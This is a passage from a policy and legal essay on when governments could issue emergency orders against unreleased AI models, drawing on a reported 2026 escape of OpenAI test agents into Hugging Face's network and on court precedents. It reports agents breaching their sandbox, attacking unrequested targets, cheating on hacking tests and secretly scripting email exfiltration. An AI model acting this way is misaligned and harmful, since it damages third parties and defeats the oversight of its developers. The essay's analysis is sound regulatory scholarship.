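All this assumes that an official knew what OpenAI knew, and none did. If OpenAI had been required to report the 27 June alert within 72 hours, as New York's law requires for safety incidents, officials would have heard by 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face. Under California's usual 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived on 12 July, during the attack. Neither deadline would have helped unless the law counted an escape into the developer's own network as an incident.

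EU rules probably would not have required a report about Internal Model 1 because, as The Next Web points out, the duty to report serious incidents covers only models on the market. Regulators could argue that the duty applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Those records would be more useful to a later inquiry than to an official responding during an attack.

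On 16 July, harm had already happened and the agents were still active, so even the strict test might have been met. But an emergency order has to name someone. Law enforcement did not know whose model it was, and OpenAI did not know that its model was responsible. If officials had held a list of the companies running hacking tests that week, they could have phoned each one and asked it to check, which would have been quicker than any order.

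OpenAI has since adopted its own faster rule, which requires staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. A regulator could do more by making such a rule compulsory in advance and checking that staff obey it than by trying to issue an order that quickly.

### Harm as an established fact

Some people read these events as proof that an undeployed model can cause harm. In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in India that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events happening". Hugging Face had private data and code taken and had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot".

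Those who say an unreleased model can cause harm are right on that narrow question. In July 2026, a model that existed only inside its developer harmed Hugging Face, which was not a customer of the model and had agreed to nothing. The theft argument was vulnerable to the objection that the danger is only a forecast, but that objection does not apply here because there is now a record of what happened.

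The damage can also be read as limited. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, OpenAI's customers were unaffected, and nobody was hurt. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Delangue strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The harm was far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing.

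These facts are accurate, but the loss was small more because of what the agents were looking for than because of what they could reach. They had administrator-level access to several groups of servers, and they altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, although the change never reached a live product. Many people download models from Hugging Face and run them on their own machines, so an agent with the same access and a task that called for altering files could have done much wider damage. This damage is hypothetical, so an official relying on it would need to show why such a task was likely. The incident is still better evidence than a measurement of hacking skill alone, because the agents actually got in.

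### Can better containment solve the problem?

People who play down the incident usually add that it was a security failure, which engineers know how to fix. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, argues that instructions to a model cannot make up for weak infrastructure. Anthropic's cases support this, since a correct network setting would have prevented them. OpenAI also reports that, in a later evaluation, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

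The monitoring figure should be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident, when it already knew how the agents had behaved, so the monitors were likely to do well on that behaviour. The hundredfold drop has a different weakness, because it came from adding protections that testers deliberately leave off when they want to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI could keep them on, but it would then learn less about the model's full ability.

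OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but the agents got through using previously unknown flaws. The repairs of early July held for about a day. The company has since isolated its tests more thoroughly and required monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. These steps should make a repeat much less likely, but the engineers could not foresee the July route and cannot be certain that no others remain.

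Better containment also helps only if testers use it. Trajectory Labs ran its Gemini tests three months after OpenAI's disclosure, and its agents still reached a live website. Changes to the model can also have unintended effects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that this behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

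If containment can be repaired, that is a reason to keep an emergency order short. The reactors that closed in 1979 reopened once their owners had made the necessary checks and repairs. After July, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the safeguards worked, accepting significant cost and delay. On 27 June, an official could have required a similar hold on one test and lifted the order as soon as an outsider had confirmed the repair.

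## Is a dangerous capability enough on its own?

After July 2026, an official who wanted to restrict OpenAI's unreleased model could point to what it had done to Hugging Face. For most undeployed models, the official would have only test results. Those can show that a model is hazardous, but an emergency order also needs some reason to think the hazard will soon injure someone.

### What a capability test measures

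In a capability test, testers give a model a task that resembles part of a harmful act, such as breaking into a practice network or answering hard questions about viruses, and record how often it succeeds.

Even after a model scores high on a dangerous-capability test, four more things have to happen before anyone gets hurt. Someone must have access to the model, as a thief, an employee or a customer. Someone must intend harm, or the model must act harmfully without being asked. Someone must have the practical skill to do any part of the job the model can't. Finally, the defences have to fail, including the developer's filters, the victim's security and the police.

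A user's practical skill matters most for biological weapons, because making them takes laboratory work. In a cyberattack, the model can do most of the work itself, so a high score on a hacking test indicates a more direct route to harm than a high score on a biology test.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory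 on tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use in gene therapy.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A gap that small could easily be chance. Models of that period outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so a model can score well on such tests without clearly helping novices in the laboratory. The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and the researchers suggest that novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

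Too few people finished for the trial to rule out that the models helped. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When they pooled the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before they stopped.

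The trial removed obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. But a real attacker might know more biology than the participants or be better at questioning a model, and newer models are stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. An official would need more than a biology score to prove imminent danger, and this trial would not be enough for a developer to prove safety.

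### Practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents' hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The agent has to reach a goal on the network, such as finding protected data.

One cyber range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company's network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in 2 of 10 attempts. Only Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the range before. At that point no model had finished a harder range that imitates an industrial control system. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a second-hand account, reports that Mythos had finished the harder range by AISI's update of 13 May 2026. It also reports that Mythos had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs.

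Such scores can be too low or too high. On The Last Ones, AISI found that models kept getting further as testers let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit would have understated their skill. AISI also found models cheating in all its tests of hacking ability, which can inflate a score.

Tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, went beyond practice networks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular describes having models attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. On the easy tasks, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra.

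AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra to find out what it would do, as well as what it could do. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the simulated targets included maintainers of open-source software. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's hacking filters off, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

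Nobody had asked for those attacks, so the test gives some evidence about intent, which a skill score does not measure. But the rate depends heavily on the setting. Socket also describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which monitors raised 34 serious flags against Astra and 73 against Sol, the older model. Astra looked less dangerous than Sol in this simulation and more dangerous in the other, so an official could not use either rate to predict how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use.

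A practice network may also have no security staff to notice an intruder and cut it off, and a simulated maintainer can't phone a colleague to ask whether a message is genuine. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the UK's science department (DSIT) and cyber security agency (NCSC), cautions that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. The Hugging Face break-in removed some of that doubt, but officials can't estimate from a single break-in how often the next model would succeed.

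### What developers mean by "Critical"

AI companies sort their models by dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, has a High level and a Critical level. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI must also reduce the risks of developing it, "irrespective of deployment plans".

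In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after strong results in early tests, it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that this assessment was preliminary, not a classification. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

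"Cannot rule out" means that testing has not settled whether the model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025, adding precautions as its models came near the High level. That is sensible for a company deciding how to treat its own product. But a government order based only on that uncertainty would conflict with the Michigan ruling, in which the judges rejected a "mere possibility" of harm as insufficient.

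The September decision was firmer, but it still described only a capability, and the words "with the right tools and access" leave open whether anyone dangerous would have them. OpenAI also later released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that the company had strengthened its protections against harmful hacking, isolated its internal work on Astra more strictly and encrypted the checkpoints. OpenAI evidently did not think a Critical model was about to hurt people. It has a commercial interest in that judgment, but an official treating the label as proof of imminent harm would have to explain why the company that applied it was wrong about the danger.

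Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 concerns help with new weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2. Researchers can partly check for CB-1 by experiment, because the participants in the laboratory trial were roughly the kind of people that level covers. Running the same experiment for CB-2 would be unethical because it would mean asking a team to invent a weapon.

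These levels would make poor legal triggers. The companies wrote them and can change them, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was doing so. As with Anthropic's risk ratings, companies would also become less candid if a "Critical" rating triggered an emergency order. A legislature could adopt the substance of the thresholds but have someone other than the companies judge whether a model meets them.

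### Lead in petrol

Judges faced a similar problem with pollution in the 1970s, when scientists suspected harm that they could not yet prove. Congress had let EPA control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years. Cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air, but people also took in lead from food, water and old paint, so no one could say how much harm the petrol did. The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

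In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit voted five to four to uphold the agency's cuts to lead in gasoline. Judge Wright wrote that danger combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. He gave the example of a town in the path of a hurricane, which is in danger even if the storm turns away.

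If that reasoning applied to emergency orders, a small probability of harm could justify an order against a model that could help kill thousands. But Wright limited the idea. In a note, he cited a ruling that the worst kind of reactor accident was so unlikely that a regulator could give it minimal attention. He also pointed out that Congress uses stronger phrases, such as "imminent and substantial endangerment", when it wants more certainty than "will endanger" requires. He described "imminent hazard", the pesticide law's phrase in the aldrin and dieldrin case, as also more rigorous. EPA had taken comments, including from the companies, for nearly three years before it made the rule.

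Officials have still tried to apply this reasoning to emergency law. EPA guidance cites *Ethyl* to support a precautionary reading of the agency's emergency power over air pollution. Trilling (1981) examined how *Ethyl* bore on the waste statute, under which the government was then alleging an imminent and substantial endangerment in 59 of its 61 lawsuits. Courts later read that statute to mean that a present risk is enough, which is close to what EPA wanted.

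### Three expected deaths

An invented example shows why it matters whether the law weighs the severity of a possible harm. Suppose a government's ordinary procedure takes two years. Experts think there is a 1 per cent chance that someone who wants to commit mass murder will get hold of a particular unreleased model in that time. If he does, there is a 30 per cent chance that he has the skill and equipment to make a weapon with its help. If he makes one, there is a 10 per cent chance that it gets past every defence and kills 10,000 people.

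The chance of the whole chain is 1% × 30% × 10% = 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300. Multiplying that by 10,000 deaths gives 3 expected deaths. This is an average over many imagined cases, and in nearly all of them nobody dies. Suppose the cracked wall from the discussion of imminence, which had about a 21% chance of falling within two years, would kill two people if it fell.

| | Cracked wall | Unreleased model |
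|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm in two years | 21% | 0.03% |
| Deaths if it happens | 2 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 0.42 | 3 |
| Passes a test of at least a one-in-ten chance? | Yes | No |
| Passes a test of at least one expected death? | No | Yes |

If the law requires that harm be likely, the official can act against the wall but not the model, whose chance of causing harm would have to be more than 300 times higher to qualify. If the test is probability multiplied by severity, the model is about seven times as urgent as the wall. An official who wanted to save as many lives as possible would prefer the second test.

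The multiplication is also easier to abuse. Anyone can reach three expected deaths by imagining a big enough disaster, because a 1-in-333,000 chance of a million deaths gives the same answer. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the three estimates were three times too high, the true figure would be about 0.1 deaths, and if each were three times too low, it would be 81. Judges may distrust such estimates. Three of the dissenting judges in *Ethyl* signed an opinion that called EPA's science "shoddy", although EPA had decades of research on lead, far more than anyone has on AI.

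The estimates also depend on each other. The 30 per cent must apply to people who have managed to get a secret model, who are probably more capable than the novices in the laboratory trial. For a hacking model that does the skilled work itself, the figure might be 90 per cent, which would triple the total. But most cyberattacks would kill far fewer than 10,000 people.

A legislature could combine the two tests by setting a minimum probability and, above that minimum, letting the required probability fall as the likely harm grew. The minimum would ensure that the size of an imagined disaster could never justify an order by itself. Choosing it would be hard. A minimum of 1 in 1,000 would prevent the official from acting against the invented model, while 1 in 10,000 would allow her to act.

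### The ore plant on Lake Superior

Proving danger does not always justify a shutdown. The Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibres similar to asbestos, which causes cancer in workers who breathe it. People in Duluth and other cities drank the lake water, but nobody knew whether swallowing the fibres was harmful. In April 1974, after hearing more than 100 witnesses over 139 days, a federal judge ordered the plant to close immediately.

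In *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit considered a court-ordered study of tissue from recently dead Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years. The study found virtually no fibres that could have come from the plant. The judges did not think this cleared the company, because the samples covered only a tiny part of each body, but they gave the study heavy weight as evidence that there was no emergency. The laboratory trial of novices deserves similar treatment. In both studies, researchers looked for the link between a hazard and an injury and found little sign of it, which weakens the argument for urgency more than the argument for concern.

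The appeals judges could not say that harm was more likely than not. They still found that the waste endangered public health, and that this was enough to make Reserve stop dumping it. But they held that the trial judge had been wrong to close the plant immediately, because the health effects were uncertain and closure would certainly have hurt a company with more than 3,000 workers. They gave Reserve, which had offered to spend $243 million on changes, a reasonable time to move its waste disposal onto land. It had to start cutting its air pollution straight away, because the evidence that breathing the fibres was harmful was stronger. *Last milepost in the taconite case*, in Resources, reported that the dumping would continue until 1980, when the company would finish a disposal site on land.

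Under this approach, an alarming test score would justify a deadline more easily than a halt. The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking tests connected to outside networks, so an official could make the developer disconnect them this week but give it several months to rebuild the security around its stored weights.

There are two reasons to set shorter deadlines for AI than Reserve got. First, Reserve's plant had been running since 1955, so researchers could look for harm in people who had drunk the water for years. An unreleased model has no such record, so the absence of known victims is less reassuring. Second, the harm from asbestos builds up gradually with each year of dumping, whereas a single theft can make a model impossible to recall.

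### Can harm be imminent before the developer decides to release?

A developer that has not decided to release a model could argue that harm from release can't be imminent. Until it decides to, no customer can misuse the model, and the government can act when the decision comes. *Clapper* offers some support, since the plaintiffs' injury there depended partly on choices that officials had not yet made. The argument is strong when the developer has shelved the model and would need months to prepare it for customers.

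The case for waiting for a final decision is much weaker if the company can decide and release the model faster than the government can respond. Suppose officials had opened a 45-day procedure on 10 August 2026, when Help Net Security reported that Astra might be at the Critical level. They would have finished on 24 September, three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. If they had waited for the final decision, they would have had to issue an emergency order or act after the model was already in use.

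Acting after release is sometimes good enough. If customers reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off within minutes, and by waiting the government loses only the chance to prevent harm the customers have already done. OpenAI also restricted Astra's strongest hacking functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But if a developer publishes the weights, the last chance to prevent harm comes before publication, much as it came before the outage in the example of the deteriorating nuclear plant.

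A court could also look at what the company usually does. In the 1974 coal case, judges asked what would happen when normal mining resumed. A company that trains models to sell them will normally release a finished one, so a judge could reasonably assume that release was coming unless the company showed otherwise. A judge would find it harder to assume this about a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

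The argument also covers only harm that comes through release. Theft, misuse by staff and an escape during testing can all happen while the company is still deciding whether to release a model. This is presumably why OpenAI's policy requires protection at the Critical level regardless of its release plans. In August OpenAI accepted that it needed stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

The developer's argument would be much stronger if the law required companies to give 60 days' notice before releasing a model above some level of capability. Officials could then complete a 45-day procedure before the release, and the fact that the company had not yet decided to release the model would give them real protection.

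### When open models catch up

Even a well-founded halt may achieve little if someone else soon publishes an equally capable model. AISI compared leading open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones on hacking tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models from Chinese companies, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

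Suppose open models would match the invented model after six months. From then on, a murderer could use an open model instead of stealing the invented one. If the three expected deaths were spread evenly over two years, halting the model could prevent only the 0.75 expected in the first six months. That is a quarter of the total, but the developer would still bear the full cost of the halt.

The government can reasonably answer that a short lead makes speed more important. A two-year procedure would end 18 months after the capability had become public, so intervention would be useful only if it came early. Six months would also give hospitals and power companies time to repair their software, and the developer could use the halted model to find the flaws for them, if the order allowed it.

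An unreleased model's lead over open models may also be longer than the lead AISI measured, because AISI counted from a closed model's release and an unreleased model may be well ahead of anything on sale. Rivals also can't copy it by distillation without access to it. AISI's comparison covers only hacking. In biology, developers of open models can leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found that this worked on protein models, although further training might undo it.

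The FRONTIER Act already takes some account of open models. When the danger is help with a weapon, the Act covers only help that the public can't get elsewhere, so the Secretary could not renew an order on that ground once an open model offered the same help.

When the danger is what the developer's own model might do, it makes no difference whether similar open models exist. OpenAI's agents would have broken into Hugging Face whether or not anyone could download a model with the same skills, and suspending the test would have stopped them.
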